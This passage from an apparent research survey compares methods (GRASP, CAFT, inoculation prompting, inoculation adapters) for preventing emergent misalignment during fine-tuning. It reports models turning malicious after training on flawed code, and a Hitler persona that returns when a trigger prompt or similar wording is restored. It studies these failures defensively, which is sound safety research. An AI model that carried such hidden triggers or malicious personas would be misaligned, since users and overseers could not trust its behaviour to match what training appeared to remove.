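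Gilligan-Lee and colleagues similarly object that training should remove the new correlation and not the concept, because the pretrained model may need the concept for the task. Their method, GRASP, leaves the activations intact and blocks changes to the model's weights along the unwanted direction. In the cup example, w₂ would stay at 0.2 and w₁ would become 0.8, which gives the correct output of 4.

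GRASP also doesn't need anyone to label the direction. It fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way, takes the strongest single pattern in the weight changes, then restarts fine-tuning with that pattern blocked. The table gives results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The intended task was to write flawed code, so a high score in the last column means the model learned the task.

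| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned answers | Flawed code |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 39.9% |
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, main directions | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Weight changes blocked along a labelled direction, one pass through the data | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| The same, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Applying CAFT to the main directions eliminated most of the misalignment, but the model learned only about 83% of what ordinary fine-tuning taught it about the task. When CAFT was applied to the labelled direction, a second pass through the data brought back most of the misalignment. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model finding other directions to encode the persona.

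GRASP did better without a label, but it assumes that the unwanted trait is one strong, uniform pattern and that the task is complex and varied. If the task were simple, such as answering in capital letters, the strongest pattern might be the task itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that someone can inspect the pattern and judge whether to remove it, but that judgment again depends on a person's view of what is relevant.

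CAFT did less well in a wider comparison. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) tested a modified version on nine combinations of wanted and unwanted traits in models from five families. On average, inoculation prompting gave a better trade-off between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. The modified version derived its directions from separate examples of the unwanted trait rather than from the fine-tuning data, so the result may not fully apply to the original method.

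### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the text of the training examples rather than directly editing the model's internals. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish, all-capitals answers to maths questions. They wanted the model to learn only the capitals, so they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. When tested on new questions without that instruction, the trained model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead had the opposite effect.

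A simple formula shows why this can work. Let g be the strength of the trait by default and p the additional strength when the prompt is present. If every training example includes the prompt and shows the trait at full strength, training requires only that

g + p = 1

Suppose the model already follows the prompt fairly well, so that p starts at 0.9 and g at 0. Gradient descent raises both by 0.05. If the model doesn't follow the prompt at all, both start at 0 and end at 0.5, so half of the trait becomes the default. Without any prompt in training, g has to reach 1.

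This agrees with *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), which found that prompts work better if they strongly bring out the unwanted behaviour before training. Tan and colleagues also found that the prompt has to describe the trait. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from flawed code, and so did a longer prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code. A prompt worded much like the longer one that didn't mention errors had no such effect. The description can be quite general. Mentioning "an unusual token", without saying which, was enough to stop a model from turning malicious in response to a secret trigger.

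Inoculation prompting has also worked outside small experiments. Riché and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% when a production model was trained with reinforcement learning.

### What brings the trait back?

The formula also predicts that the trait returns at full strength when the prompt is restored, because g + p is still 1. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this with a dataset that teaches a model to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question has a certain format. Without inoculation, models trained on it gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. After training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time, but the rate was close to 100% when that prompt was restored.

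Other prompts also triggered the persona, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The rates varied greatly between training runs. When asked to be funny, some models never gave Hitler's name, while others gave it 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

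The trained models evidently responded to the wording of the prompt as well as its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same problem with an invented word instead of an ordinary description. The models had learned the word itself as a shortcut, so sentences that negated it often still produced misaligned behaviour.

Training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, reduces the problem in some models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. When GPT-4.1 had trained on its own answers, harmless or opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment. In a similar experiment, training on self-generated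 answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

Harmless prompts do not always bring the trait back. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the experiment with false answers on Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned responses among 721. This agrees with the low rates Dubiński and colleagues had found for the same model and dataset, but the repetition used a single training run.

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an *inoculation adapter*, a small add-on to the model that they train on separate examples of the unwanted trait. They attach it while the model learns the task and then discard it, so no user can restore it with a prompt. In three experiments designed to reveal hidden triggers, the basic version of the adapter added none, whereas inoculation prompting produced many.

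Adapters also work for traits that a prompt cannot bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French and encoded with a cipher. The model could not use the cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt failed to stop the model from learning it. With an adapter, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher. But the basic adapter suppressed more of the desired trait than inoculation prompting did. The uncertainty across the nine experiments is also too large to say how much better adapters are overall.

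An adapter needs examples of the unwanted trait rather than a description. Feature traces similarly let a person show a robot a feature they cannot name. But someone still has to know that the trait is a risk. Nobody expected training on flawed code to make a model malicious until researchers observed it, so a list of unwanted traits written before then would probably have left out malice.

### Is an internal concept like a feature on a list?

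CAFT is a state abstraction, except that it applies to the network's internal state. Removing a direction merges all texts whose activations differ only along that direction. This is safe if the correct answer is the same for all of those texts.

Nobody can list those texts, however. With LGA, a person can see in the masked image that the orange is missing. In the game agents that use readable concepts, a fixed formula defines "distance". A direction inside a language model is named only afterwards, from the passages that activate it most, and the name may not fit other passages.

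A direction that matches the right concept may still not control the behaviour its name suggests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows, in a small artificial network where the true features are known, that a sparse autoencoder can find exactly the right direction and still fail to activate it when the feature is present. Researchers can check for this by switching the direction off and measuring whether only the intended output changes.

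Inoculation prompting is less like a state abstraction because it doesn't merge any situations. It adds a feature, the prompt, that distinguishes training from use, and the model can tie the unwanted trait to that feature. A mask hides the bowl's position from the cup robot, but an inoculated model can still show the trait if its input contains something like the prompt.

A single word can also correspond to several representations inside a network. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) distinguishes concepts that have largely the same internal representation across datasets and prompt styles from concepts that do not. If the representation of malice varies in this way, removing one direction leaves others that training can still use, which would explain why misalignment returned on the second pass through the flawed code.
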